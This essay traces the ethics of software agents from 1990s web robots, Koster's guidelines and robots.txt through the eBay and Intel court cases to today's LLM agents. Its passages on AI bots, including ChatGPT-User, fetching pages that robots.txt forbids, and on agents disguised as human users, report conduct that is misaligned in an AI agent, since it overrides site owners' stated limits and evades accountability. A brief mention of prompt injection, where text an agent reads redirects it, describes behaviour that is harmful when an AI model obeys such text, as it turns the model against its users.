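# What software-agent researchers of the 1990s worried about: ethics, accountability and the lessons for today's AI agents

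## What was a software agent in the 1990s, and who was worried about it?

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or organisation without waiting for a command at each step. Computer scientists had written about such programs since the 1970s, but the idea reached a wide public only in the 1990s, when the World Wide Web gave programs many new places to act. The agents of that decade collected web pages, sorted mail, fetched files and, more often in plans than in practice, shopped for their users. The people who built agents and the people whose machines were affected by them argued over how an agent should behave, how far its user should trust it and who should pay for any damage it did. Those arguments have resumed now that companies sell agents built on large language models, which can do far more than their predecessors.

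A widely quoted definition came from Pattie Maes, who directed the Autonomous Agents group at MIT's Media Lab. In November 1995 she described autonomous agents as computational systems that "inhabit some complex dynamic environment", "sense and act autonomously" in it, and so "realize a set of goals or tasks for which they are designed". In *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design*, Heckman and Wobbrock (1999) examined that definition phrase by phrase to find where legal problems might arise. A software agent's environment may be a mailbox, a file system or the whole Internet. The most important word in the definition is "autonomously". Maes wrote in *Intelligent Software* that the ordinary software of the time did nothing unless a person gave a command by keyboard, mouse or touch screen. An agent takes on a task and keeps going while its user does something else, so the user may not be there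 to stop it.

Many people in the field doubted that any definition would hold, so examples are more useful here than definitions. Nwana (1996), in *Software Agents*, a survey from the laboratories of the British telephone company BT, put the chance of a consensus at "nil" and preferred to treat "agent" as an umbrella term. One writer he cited counted even print monitors and automatic fax redialling as agents, and Maes herself thought the agents then on sale "barely justify the name".

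### Four kinds of agent

A web robot, also called a crawler, spider or wanderer, fetches a web page, then the pages it links to, and so on. Matthew Gray of MIT wrote one of the first, the World Wide Web Wanderer, in the spring of 1993. He wanted to discover new websites, and soon began counting them. In *Measuring the Growth of the Web*, he reported 130 sites in June 1993 and 23,500 two years later, based on monthly runs of the program. Martijn Koster, a web administrator who kept a public list of active robots, pointed out in *The Web Robots FAQ* that names like "wanderer" and "spider" are misleading, because a robot stays on its own computer and requests documents from other computers.

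An interface agent worked much closer to its user. Maxims, from Maes's group, ran alongside the Eudora mail program. It tracked what the user did with each message and, once it had enough examples, displayed a recommended action in an extra column, according to MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (1995). If a user always forwarded mail containing the word "meeting" to an assistant, the agent would eventually offer to do so automatically, without anyone having written a rule for it. An agent of this type could also query other users' agents when it encountered an unfamiliar kind of message.

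The word softbot, short for "software robot", comes from the University of Washington, where researchers built an agent that issued commands to a Unix computer in place of a person. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, give the example request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". The user entered this request by filling in a form rather than typing a sentence, and the system translated the form into a logical formula stating that Mitchell should receive every memo that had the subject "budget" and did not contain the word "draft". To identify Mitchell, the softbot ran a standard command that lists everyone of that name at Carnegie Mellon University, and it asked the user to choose if there were several. A planning program then searched a library of possible actions. The researchers had specified what must be true before each action and what would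 be true afterwards, so the planner could look for a sequence of actions that ended with the memos delivered. If one sequence failed, it backed up and tried another.

Only mobile agents moved from one computer to another. The best-known system was Telescript, which General Magic launched on 6 January 1994 with the press release *Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services*. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes an agent that buys theatre tickets. When the agent reaches a "go" instruction, the computer sends the agent's code and current state, meaning everything it has worked out so far, across the network. The agent then resumes at its next instruction on the ticket seller's machine. Afterwards it moves to a florist's machine and orders a dozen roses for the date on the tickets.

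Agents travelled between machines to reduce the number of messages sent over the network. Suppose a user wants to delete n old files from a distant server. With ordinary remote commands, that takes one call to list the files and another for each deletion. Each call needs a request and a reply, so the total is 2(n+1) messages. An agent instructed to delete anything older than two months needs only one trip. White admitted that the electronic marketplace he had in mind for such agents did not exist yet.

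These designs put different people at risk. A badly written web robot harmed the owner of the server it visited, while a badly trained mail assistant harmed its own user. A mobile agent put both sides at risk, because the host (the computer receiving it) ran a stranger's program and the agent ran on a stranger's computer. This partly explains why the worries came from such different groups.

### Who was worried

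Researchers in artificial intelligence and user interfaces had the largest audience. In July 1994, *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional society for computing, ran a special issue on intelligent agents. Its fifteen items included Maes on agents that reduce work, Etzioni and Weld on their softbot, Joseph Bates on emotion in believable agents and a conversation with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. *The Etymology of "Agent" and "Proxy" in Computer Networking Discourse* (1998) credits the issue, along with new conferences, with bringing the term into popular use. Most of the titles in the issue concern how to build agents or what to build them for. A year later, near the end of an article in *Scientific American*, Maes asked whether users should be responsible for what their agents do and how an agent could keep its owner's personal information private, but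 she left both questions unanswered.

For web administrators, agents were an operational problem. In *Important*, a message to a mailing list of web developers, Koster (1994) wrote that robots "cause operational problems and cause people grief", and proposed a standard that would let server owners tell robots which parts of a server they were welcome to visit. He thought many robots were very useful. But in the week that he wrote *Robots in the Web* (1995), a robot requested 170 documents from his own server, one after another, and the server, which had run without trouble for weeks, crashed.

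People concerned with security were most interested in mobile agents. Telescript's designers tried to protect the host from the agents it ran. Every agent carried a permit that could limit its lifetime and its use of computing power, and the system destroyed any agent that exceeded those limits. Protecting the agent from the host was a separate problem. Alper Caglayan, an agent designer whom Heckman and Wobbrock quoted, asked how an agent carrying its own data could know "that the server will not spy on that state or modify it". Harrison, Chess and Kershenbaum, at IBM, discussed whether mobile agents were worth the trouble.

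Lawyers also worried about who would pay for the damage agents caused. Carey Heckman, who taught at Stanford Law School, and Jacob Wobbrock warned agent designers that users whose agents had caused damage would probably blame the designer. Not every engineer welcomed such concerns. Nwana reported that when some subscribers to a software agents mailing list proposed adding a financial or legal element to the definition of an agent, others derided the idea.

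These groups did not form one community and often did not read each other. Heckman and Wobbrock discussed at some length agents that enter other people's servers and use up their capacity, and found the line between permitted and forbidden visitors unclear. None of the seventeen works they cited was by an author who wrote about web robots, although Koster had proposed a way to mark such a line five years earlier. Koster wrote in his FAQ that intelligent agents had "generally little to do with networking".

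The groups were not entirely separate. Koster's 1995 paper cites the July 1994 special issue and Eichmann's *Ethical Web Agents*. Eichmann distinguished service agents, which build something for many people, such as a search index, from personal agents, which act for one person. *An HTTP-based Infrastructure for Mobile Agents* also cites Eichmann, in the same paragraph as the softbot and the doubters at IBM. Reference lists are weak evidence of who read whom, but these suggest that the engineers at least knew of one another, and that the widest gap was between the lawyers and the administrators.

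### How urgent was it?

Nwana's survey is the best single record of what the field thought it was leaving for later. Its sixth part, *Some General Issues and the Future of Agents*, names four open issues:

- **Privacy.** How does a user make sure that an agent keeps private matters private while acting on the user's behalf?
- **Relinquished authority.** Nwana imagined a user coming home after a long day to find that an agent had negotiated for and bought a used car, or had run up a huge credit card bill.
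- **Legal responsibility.** Somebody buys an agent off the shelf and customises it, and it gives bad advice to other agents, at a cost to other people. Is the company that wrote it liable, or the user who customised it, or both?
- **Ethics.** Here he mostly repeated other people's rules of conduct, Eichmann's for web agents and Etzioni and Weld's for softbots.

He judged that "such issues are not that critical immediately" but would become so in the medium to long term. He expected society to have to confront the legal and ethical issues only when agents were in large-scale use, which he thought was more than seven years away. Until then, he expected mail filters and calendar schedulers. He wrote that limited agents were only just about to leave the laboratories.

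Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist known for his work on design, had taken a different view in the 1994 special issue, writing that "the main difficulties I foresee are social, not technical". Nwana quoted this and disagreed, because he expected extremely demanding technical problems. But he granted that Norman had asked the right question about how people would think of agents and deal with them.

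The two were closer than that exchange suggests. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, the book version of the article, Norman (1997) named two conditions for making agents acceptable. The first was technical, a design that guarantees everything is under control. The second was that users should feel sure of this. They should be able to find out what an agent has done for them, trace its steps and undo any they object to, and it should take no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission. Norman compared this to bank statements, which people want to be able to check even though they seldom find a mistake. Much of this second condition is also engineering, and he added that nobody yet knew how to do it.

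Norman also worried that people would expect too much of agents, because a human face and a friendly manner lead users to assume a human level of understanding. He advised that any program with such a face should also offer an alternative for people who did not want one.

They differed mainly on timing. Norman wanted engineers and lawmakers to deal with privacy "now" because of a mail system he had seen demonstrated. In the demonstration, an incoming message contained an agent that searched the recipient's address book and sent the results back to the sender. The agent asked permission first, but Norman pointed out that another one might ask for one thing and do something else.

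Nwana's forecast was reasonable for the clever assistants he was mainly writing about, which were still mostly demonstrations, but it was already wrong for web robots. The Eichmann rules that he copied into his list addressed a problem administrators had at the time, and Koster's server had crashed the year before the survey came out because a program fetched pages too fast. That program was not intelligent in any interesting sense. The harm depended on how much access a program had and how quickly it acted, which the field missed when it tied the timing of the ethical questions to the arrival of smarter agents.

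### Agents built on language models

An LLM agent is a software agent whose decisions come from a large language model. Developers train such a model on an enormous quantity of text, so that it can continue whatever text it receives, and then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. On its own the model only produces text. A surrounding program turns the text into action, and does so in a loop:

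1. The program gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, for instance a web browser, a command line or a payment service.
2. The model writes either an answer or a request to use one of the tools.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes the next step, and so on until it declares the task finished or somebody, or some preset limit, stops it.

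By December 2026 such agents are ordinary commercial products, and many software developers work with them daily.

Today a user can give an LLM agent the sentence about the Mitchell memo as it stands, with no form or logical formula. The agent might search the address book, open a few files to see which are final versions, and write a covering note. Nobody has to describe each action to it in advance, as the Washington researchers did for their softbot, because the model learned in training how mail programs and file systems work. Etzioni and Weld already wanted their softbot to treat a request as a hint about what the user meant, and Maxims already learned its behaviour from examples. But Maxims learned only a single user's mail habits, and the softbot could use only facilities that somebody had modelled for it.

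The older method had one advantage. Etzioni and Weld described their type of planner as provably sound, meaning that any plan it produced would achieve the stated goal if certain explicit assumptions held. An LLM agent has no such proof, and its developers find out what it will do largely by trying it. It also takes in the user's instructions and the contents of a web page or an e-mail as the same kind of text, so a stranger who writes something the agent reads may be able to redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection.

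## How should a program behave on someone else's server?

Web administrators had to deal with this question first, because robots were already appearing in their logs by 1993. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) lists the problems they caused. Some robots swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others entered parts of a site that were unsuitable for robots: temporary files, duplicated pages, very deep trees of generated pages, and scripts that took an action when requested, such as recording a vote.

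Servers of the time could not handle many requests at once. Koster tried 20 simultaneous retrievals on his own server, and within minutes it slowed to a crawl. He also described "black holes", where a script returns a page that links to another page one level further down, and each new page does the same, so /pit/a/ leads to /pit/a/a/ and so on without end. A robot that enters one keeps requesting pages until it reaches some limit or somebody stops it.

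The administrator often could not find anyone to complain to. One robot fetched the same sequence of about 100 documents three times in four days, and "finger", the usual command for seeing who was using a remote machine, did not work on its computer. Nobody published results from it. Koster (1993), in *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, gave this robot as an example of how not to run one.

### Koster's guidelines

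The guidelines are dated 1993, although Koster kept adding to them (one of his bad examples dates from January 1994). He began by discouraging readers from writing a robot at all. He wrote that robots strained networks and computers all over the world, that many spiders already existed, and that a newcomer could perhaps use the data one of them had collected. He advised anyone who still wanted to write a robot to make it go only a few levels deep and not try to retrieve the entire Web.

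Koster's next concern was accountability, by which he meant that an annoyed administrator could reach a person. HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages from servers, lets a program send extra information with each request. Koster wanted robot writers to put the robot's name in the "User-agent" field and their own e-mail address in the "From" field. He also wanted them to announce the robot on a newsgroup before running it, and to warn their own system administrator, who would rather hear about trouble from them than from strangers.

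Koster also advised operators to be present while their robot ran, staying logged in so that people could contact them and suspending it over the weekend. He knew that this would make the job take longer, but he saw no reason to hurry.

Much of the rest is practical advice on not wasting other people's resources:

- Test on your own servers first, then do a small run and estimate how the results would scale to thousands of documents.
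- Request only file types the robot can handle, and where possible ask only for a document's description, or for the document only if it has changed.
- Remember every address visited, and check whether two names belong to the same machine.
- Do not fill in search forms. The Fish Search, a robot built into a browser, did this, and Koster pointed out that it might send a search for "cars" to a database of people with computer science PhDs.
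- Keep logs, and build in commands to pause the robot or make it skip a server.

If the robot upset somebody, its operator should keep it away from that person's site and not lecture them on why the project was worthwhile. Since the operator had used many people's resources, the operator should also give something back by publishing the results, preferably with the raw data so that others would not need to run their own robots.

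Most of these duties fall on the operator. The program needs only a name, a memory, a log and a timer to meet the very few that remain.

### How slow is slow enough?

Koster wrote that fetching one document a minute was a lot better than one a second, and that one every five minutes was better still. These are severe limits. Eichmann's own robot, the RBSE Spider, produced a graph of about 36,000 web pages when he ran it in February 1994. If all those pages had been on one server, fetching them would have taken 10 hours at one a second and 25 days at one a minute. At one every five minutes it would have taken 125 days, and many of the pages would have changed by then.

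Koster suggested a way out, which was to rotate requests among servers. The wait then applies to each server separately, and the robot can visit others in the meantime. Suppose the 36,000 pages are spread evenly over 500 servers, with 72 on each:

| Wait between requests to the same server | All pages on one server | 500 servers, in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 hours | 72 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 12.5 days | 36 minutes |
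| 1 minute | 25 days | 72 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 125 days | 6 hours |

With a wait of one minute, the robot fetches more than eight pages a second in total, but each server receives at most one request a minute. If the robot waits a time *d* between requests to the same server, a crawl without rotation takes *d* times the total number of pages. With rotation, it takes roughly *d* times the number of pages on the largest server, provided the robot's computer and connection can keep up.

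Even when a robot rotates among servers, the largest server can still be a problem. Eichmann's graph contained 12,398 pages with exactly five links each, which he attributed to an online thesaurus with a very regular structure. If those pages were all on one machine, a robot would have needed almost nine days to fetch them at one page a minute, or 43 days at one every five minutes.

Rotating requests among servers also doesn't reduce the load on the network near the robot, which has to carry everything. This point came up in an argument in October 1994, when Nick Arnett told a mailing list that his spider would hit servers "fairly hard". Roy Fielding, who had written a robot for finding broken links, called this "just plain irresponsible", because it would affect every connection between the two sites, and demanded a delay of at least 15 to 30 seconds. Connolly (1994), in *No Nasty Robots!*,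 replied that his company, HaL, had gathered abstracts of 10,000 web documents for a CD-ROM without visiting any site more than once a minute. Getting the rotation to work had taken "only a few hours of head-scratching and testing". Politeness therefore took the programmer little work, at least on that scale, and a robot writer who ignored the guidelines could not claim they were impractical.

### robots.txt

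The guidelines depended on robot writers reading them, and they gave administrators no way to tell a robot to stay out of a particular directory. The standard Koster proposed in February 1994 provided a way to do this and required no change to servers, browsers or HTTP. By 30 June, most robot authors on his mailing list had agreed on a version of it.

The administrator places a plain text file at a fixed address on the server, /robots.txt. A robot fetches this file before anything else and looks for the rules that apply to its own name. A short file might look like this:

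```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /vote/
Disallow: /calendar/

User-agent: linkchecker
Disallow:
```

The asterisk stands for any robot that the file does not name. Such robots should not request any address that begins with /vote/ or /calendar/. The calendar might be an endless series of generated months. The robot called linkchecker may go anywhere, because the empty "Disallow" line forbids nothing. A single slash after "Disallow" would close the whole site.

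An obvious drawback at the time was that only the server's administrator could edit the file, so someone who just kept pages there had no direct say. According to the 1994 consensus document, the standard "is not enforced by anybody". Koster (1996), in *A Method for Web Robots Control*, a more rigorous draft that added "Allow" lines, wrote that it was "solely up to the visiting robot" to consult the file and act on it. He also pointed out that a list of forbidden addresses might help people find things they were not supposed to know about.

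The file covered only part of what the guidelines asked for. It let an administrator say where a robot should not go, but not how fast it should go elsewhere.

### Eichmann's two sets of duties

Eichmann approved of both the guidelines and the /robots.txt file, which he mistakenly called /robots.html. His RBSE Spider was one of Koster's better examples, since administrators who noticed it in their logs had been able to find its authors and talk to them. But he thought that opponents of robots were asking how to limit the use of resources when the important question was how to make the Web more useful to people who could no longer find anything on it.

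Eichmann argued that the Web needed both service agents and personal agents because it would soon have millions of users and millions of documents on tens of thousands of servers. He thought a personal agent should take its general questions to service agents instead of searching the Web on its own. He gave the two kinds of agent different duties because they put different burdens on other people.

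| Duty | Service agent | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | People can trace its activities to its operator | People can trace its activities to its user |
| Moderation | Its pace suits the server and the network | The same |
| Openness | A community in proportion to the size of the crawl can use the results | – |
| Respect | It observes the limits that server operators set | – |
| Authority | Its information is accurate and up to date | – |
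| Appropriateness | – | It puts the right questions to the right servers |
| Vigilance | – | It does not let the user's requests have unanticipated consequences |

Eichmann acknowledged that a service agent's duties conflict. Keeping an index complete and current takes a lot of crawling, which the duties of moderation and respect restrict, but nobody will use an index that is out of date.

The gap in the "Respect" row has turned out to matter. Eichmann did not list obeying a server's restrictions among a personal agent's duties, and he did not explain why. He may have assumed that the agent would make only a few requests, much like its user, because it had already asked a search service where to look. But he wrote nothing to show that he meant to exempt personal agents from those restrictions.

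Koster was stricter and thought that nobody should distribute web robots to ordinary users. He compared a personal robot to someone who, instead of looking up bookshops in the Yellow Pages and visiting one or two, walks into every shop in the area asking for books. Some users would abuse a robot "through ignorance or arrogance", and once thousands of copies were in circulation its author could not correct a mistake in all of them. The number of possible users worried him most. Personal robots also raised a question of fairness, because each benefited only one person, while a robot that built a public index gave something back to the community. He reported that he and others had persuaded at least some authors to cancel their releases.

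Eichmann did not expect this to hold. He assumed that agents were too valuable for people to give up, even if the agents had to imitate human users to escape detection. If he was right, strict rules for personal agents would lead people to disguise them, and the duty of identity would be the first duty they abandoned.

### From courtesy to a formal standard

In 1995 Koster reported that most robot writers had adopted his guidelines and that incidents had become rarer. He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because peer pressure can work well in a small group. Eichmann knew of only twenty-odd documented spiders, and many of their writers read the same mailing list and appeared on the same public list of active robots. Koster expected more robots, and he expected some of them to misbehave.

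The robots.txt file outlived the group. According to *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026), programmers interpreted it in different ways for 25 years, until Google and Koster submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards. Google estimated at the time that about half a billion websites relied on the convention. In September 2022, the IETF published the standard as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues). It describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that these "are not a form of access authorization". An administrator who needs to keep visitors out should use a password or something similar.

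The standard mostly tidied up existing practice, but it reversed Koster's earlier advice on one point. A server sometimes answers a request for robots.txt with an error code meaning that the visitor lacks permission. In 1996 Koster recommended that a robot treat such a site as completely closed. Under the 2022 standard the robot may fetch anything. It must assume that the whole site is off limits only if the server is broken or unreachable.

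The IETF standard formalized Koster's file but not his advice to go slowly, which answered the complaint that had started the discussion. Some administrators add a "Crawl-delay" line to ask for a pause between requests. Bing has documented support for it since 2009, but Google ignores it.

### What happened when AI companies arrived

The purpose of robots.txt changed in 2023. OpenAI announced a crawler called GPTBot in August, and Google added a name for AI training to its list of crawler names in September, so publishers could now use the file to refuse AI training on their pages. Administrators in 1994 had wanted to keep servers from being overloaded and robots from getting lost, but publishers now wanted to control what happened to their text after a crawler had taken it. Rijo reports that 35.7% of the 1,000 largest websites blocked GPTBot by August 2024, up from 5% when OpenAI launched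 it.

The figure is lower across a wider range of sites. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular websites on 25 November 2026. Of the 6,368 sites whose robots.txt files AnswerIndex could read, 16.8% blocked GPTBot and 6.7% blocked the crawler for OpenAI's search service. AnswerIndex first reported 25.2% for GPTBot, because it counted 715 sites that denied access to the file as closed to all crawlers. It corrected the figure to follow the 2022 standard, though the original would have been correct under Koster's 1996 advice.

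Blocking a crawler in robots.txt can also have effects the site didn't intend. *terms.txt* (2026) describes robots.txt as a preference signal that people now expect to function as a licensing system. More than a third of the crawler requests the paper classifies come from bots that serve several purposes, so a rule meant to stop training may also remove the site from search results.

Most of the recent figures on whether AI companies obey robots.txt come from TollBit, which helps publishers monitor AI bots and charge them for access, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. TollBit compares the requests made to sites in its network with what their robots.txt files forbid. According to Digiday, it found that 30% of all page fetches by AI bots in the last quarter of 2025 broke an explicit rule. The figure was 42% for ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages needed to answer a user's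 question to ChatGPT.

The figures for the first half of 2026 are harder to interpret because two accounts of them count different things. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that about 15% of AI page-fetchers reached forbidden addresses on European sites. A few bots account for most of this, and ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each got into forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. Darth Sahara's article on a Russian technology site, *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц* (2026), gives the 15% as a share of requests in both Europe and North America, and ChatGPT-User's figure as 54% of recorded cases. The fall from 30% to 15% therefore does not establish an improvement. According to Digiday, bots ignored the instructions of the median European site nearly three times as often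 as those of the median North American site.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that TollBit counts any request to a forbidden address as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. These numbers therefore don't measure how often companies break their word. Some requests may also come from impostors, because any program can put "ChatGPT-User" in its User-agent field.

And OpenAI has made no such promise for ChatGPT-User. Its documentation separates GPTBot, which collects pages for training, and OAI-SearchBot, which supports search, from ChatGPT-User, and warns that robots.txt may not apply to the last of these because a person asked for the page. This is essentially Eichmann's distinction between service agents and personal agents, and his list gives OpenAI some support, given that "Respect" appears only on the service side. If a person may open a page in a browser, it is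 not obvious why the same person should need the site's permission to have a program open it. (Whether a website may turn such an agent away is a separate dispute.)

Koster's objection about numbers still applies, though. He feared what would happen when everybody had a robot, and that is roughly what ChatGPT-User provides. TollBit data in TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* show one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits at the end of 2025, up from one for every 200 at the beginning of the year. Between the second and fourth quarters, crawling for training fell by about 15%, while fetches to answer users' questions, which OpenAI treats as outside the rules, rose by about a third.

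Some of this growth affects smaller publishers. Digiday reports that AI bots fetched nearly 20% more pages from European sites in June 2026 than in January, with the fastest growth at local news and sports sites. The bots made 150 fetches for every visitor that an AI service referred to a European site in the first quarter, and 227 in the second. Koster had asked robot operators to give something back to the people whose resources they used, and by these figures the sites get very little. However, the figures don't measure the load on the server. A few hundred extra requests a day for plain pages would be trivial for most modern machines, but the same number could still be a nuisance if they arrived within a few seconds or were aimed at a search form.

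On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it would honour a common signal in robots.txt, so that a site owner could refuse training by several companies at once without looking up each crawler's name. The scheme is voluntary, like the original robots.txt standard of 1994, and OpenAI said it would need some months to implement it. The signal does not cover pages that ChatGPT fetches for a user.

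### Signing requests

Koster's rule about identity had a weakness, because people could give their robots any name. This hardly mattered when there were twenty robot authors, but a site that admits Google's crawler and blocks unknown ones gives other operators a reason to pass their crawlers off as Google's.

Web Bot Auth, which engineers are developing through the IETF, replaces the bare name with a cryptographic signature. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), the bot's operator holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key at a fixed place on its own web domain. The bot signs each request with the secret key, and the website looks up the public key to check the signature. An impostor can still copy a well-known bot's name, but without the secret key its signature will be missing or wrong.

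Signatures are of little use unless honest bots sign their requests. If most don't, a website that treats a missing signature as suspicious will turn away most of the bots it wants. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent and one of its crawlers around 12 October 2026. Meta did not announce the change, and DataDome, the bot-detection company that noticed it, found signatures on only a few of the requests.

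A signature also identifies the wrong party for some purposes. Eichmann wanted a personal agent to be traceable to its user, whereas Web Bot Auth traces it to the company that runs it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) presents this as a central problem for websites, which cannot tell apart the millions of people using the same agent. If one customer abuses a site through a shared agent, the site can either tolerate the abuse or block everyone who uses that agent. Cloudflare sells bot management and stands to gain from a solution, but the problem is real. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes one response, a "Hashed User ID", which is a code for a single account behind the agent. A site can then act against that account alone. A new coalition, whose members remain unnamed, is taking the question of agent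 identity to the IETF.

This would bring back something close to Eichmann's version of identity, but with a drawback he did not discuss. In 1994 the user of a robot was typically its author, who had chosen to put an e-mail address in the From field. Today the user is a member of the public who may not want every website to recognise them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, writes that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's latest meeting, and asks why anyone wants to identify them and what that would mean for the people behind them. The design depends on the reason for identifying them. Limiting the rate of requests takes only a code that stays the same for a while, but making somebody pay for damage requires a way to trace the code to a person.

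Others object to the whole direction. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defends automated access to public information as a central value of an open Internet and points out that tools for finding, preserving and analysing online material depend on it. A small archive or a lone researcher is in much the same position as the people who wrote web robots in 1993, and could lose access if websites admitted only bots backed by well-known companies.

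Eichmann's prediction about disguise has largely come true, although evasion is only part of the reason. The first AI bots to fetch pages for users announced themselves by name, as TollBit noted in its report for the second quarter of 2025, but newer systems operate a browser, and their traffic looks different to publishers. Some run inside the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that such an agent may be indistinguishable from the customer. He recommends checking signatures where they exist, but also limiting the action itself, whether a person or an agent takes it, with a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

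## May a website turn away an agent that acts for a customer?

In June 1995 Andersen Consulting, a large business consultancy, put an experimental shopping agent called BargainFinder on the Web. A user typed in the name of a music CD, and the program searched nine online record shops and listed their prices and shipping charges. Lem Bingley, a journalist who described it in about 1996, thought it neither refined nor particularly intelligent, but it made finding the best deal very easy. By the time he wrote, several of the nine shops were blocking it, and the program advised users to look through those shops themselves.

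### BargainFinder and the record shops

Andersen had not asked the shops for permission. Its makers saw no need to, because the program used the same search forms as a person with a browser, and they treated the shops' reactions as part of the experiment. The shops found out from their server logs, where the same visitor typically appeared as often as 2,000 times a day, which several shops found too much to handle.

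Two thousand visits a day is one every 43 seconds on average, not much faster than Koster's one a minute, although BargainFinder's visits probably clustered in the hours when people shop. The load came from many customers using one program, not from a runaway robot.

Jeff Leane, who worked on BargainFinder, argued that it was only an alternative interface to the shops, not really a robot. He also thought agents could reduce the load on the shops. One of the more outspoken shops that blocked agents had about two dozen images on its home page, and a browser had to request each one separately before the customer had started to look for a CD. Another shop changed its interface so that a visit from BargainFinder took one connection and one second. Some shops that the program did not cover wrote to Andersen asking to be added.

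That is a fair answer to the complaint about load, but shops also had a commercial reason to dislike the program, because a shop's name, design and recommendations count for little in a list of prices. Bingley does not report that any shop objected on this ground, but the worry would have been reasonable. In *Does Information Undermine Brand?* (2003), Waldfogel and Chen used data on the online shopping of more than 30,000 households over 13 months in 1998 and 1999. They found that people who took up price-comparison sites cut their shopping at a broad group of well-known retailers by about a tenth. A famous shop with high prices could therefore have complained about server load because it feared losing customers to cheaper, little-known shops, which had good reason to welcome the program.

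The dispute over BargainFinder never went to court. *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices*, by Crowston and MacInnes, uses the agent as an example and describes it as "now defunct."

### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

In June 1997 Kimbo Mundy, a co-founder of an auction search company called Bidder's Edge, exchanged e-mails with Peter Leeds about whether websites could keep robots out. The e-mails mention that BargainFinder carefully checked every site's robots.txt file and stopped if asked. They also raise the worry that customers using a tool to check a site was legally very different from a company doing so repeatedly and distributing the results for profit. Two and a half years later eBay sued Bidder's Edge for doing that, and the e-mails appear in the decision of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*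 (2000).

Bidder's Edge let people search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay, which had allowed it to crawl the site for 90 days in 1999 while the two companies negotiated a licence. They disagreed mainly about how Bidder's Edge should search the site. eBay wanted it to search only when a Bidder's Edge user made a request, because this would put less load on eBay's servers and give more accurate results. Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings repeatedly into its own database so that it could answer faster and alert users to new activity. In Eichmann's terms, eBay would admit something like a personal agent but not a service agent.

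Bidder's Edge stopped when eBay asked it to, then resumed in November 1999 after learning that competitors were still listing eBay's auctions. eBay blocked 169 network addresses. Bidder's Edge got around the block with a rotating set of proxy servers, which pass on requests and hide where they came from.

eBay's successful claim was for trespass to chattels, an old legal wrong that consists of interfering with somebody's movable property, as opposed to land. eBay had to show that Bidder's Edge had intentionally interfered with its computer system without authorization, and that this had caused damage. Judge Ronald Whyte had little difficulty with the lack of authorization. The site was open to the public, but only on eBay's conditions, and Bidder's Edge had used the proxies precisely because eBay had told it to stay away.

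Damage was much harder to show. Bidder's Edge made about 100,000 requests a day, which the two sides' experts put at between 1.1% and 1.5% of eBay's traffic. eBay estimated that it had lost between $45,323 and $61,804 over ten months. It calculated this by assigning Bidder's Edge a proportional share of the cost of running the whole system and assuming that the crawling had continued at its peak rate throughout. Whyte thought this was flawed because eBay had not shown that it would have spent any less if Bidder's Edge had never visited. eBay also compared the crawling to an army of 100,000 robots entering a competitor's store every day to check prices. Whyte wrote that for the comparison to be accurate, the robots would have to be invisible, get in nobody's way and make up less than 2% of customers.

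He granted the injunction anyway, on 23 May 2000. He reasoned that Bidder's Edge was depriving eBay of some of its capacity, however little, and had no legal right to do so. He also expected that if he refused, other auction search companies would start crawling the site too, and together they would slow or crash eBay's system. His order barred Bidder's Edge from copying any part of the auction database with an automated program unless eBay agreed in writing. The company could still use information it gathered in other ways.

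The judge's prediction about imitators is the better of his two reasons, and it resembles Koster's fear of what would happen once everybody had a robot. It is also speculative. The judge had expert statements, but eBay could not identify any particular disruption that Bidder's Edge had caused.

### Intel v. Hamidi

Whyte was a federal judge interpreting California law, so the state's supreme court had final authority over what that law required. It took up the question of damage three years later, in a case that did not involve robots. Kourosh Hamidi had sent six e-mails criticising Intel's employment practices to about 35,000 Intel employees, despite the company's objections. The court ruled for him by four votes to three on 30 June 2003 (Samson, *Intel Corp. v. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi*). It held that nobody can prove trespass to chattels in California without evidence of an injury to their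 property or to their legal interest in it.

Hamidi's e-mails had not slowed Intel's computers, and he had removed people from his list when they asked. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the court contrasted this with eBay's case, where it saw actual harm from the volume of traffic. So the eBay decision survived, but *Hamidi* weakened Whyte's first reason for it. After *Hamidi*, a website that wants to use this tort against a robot needs evidence of harm to its machines, and a small loss of spare capacity is unlikely to be enough.

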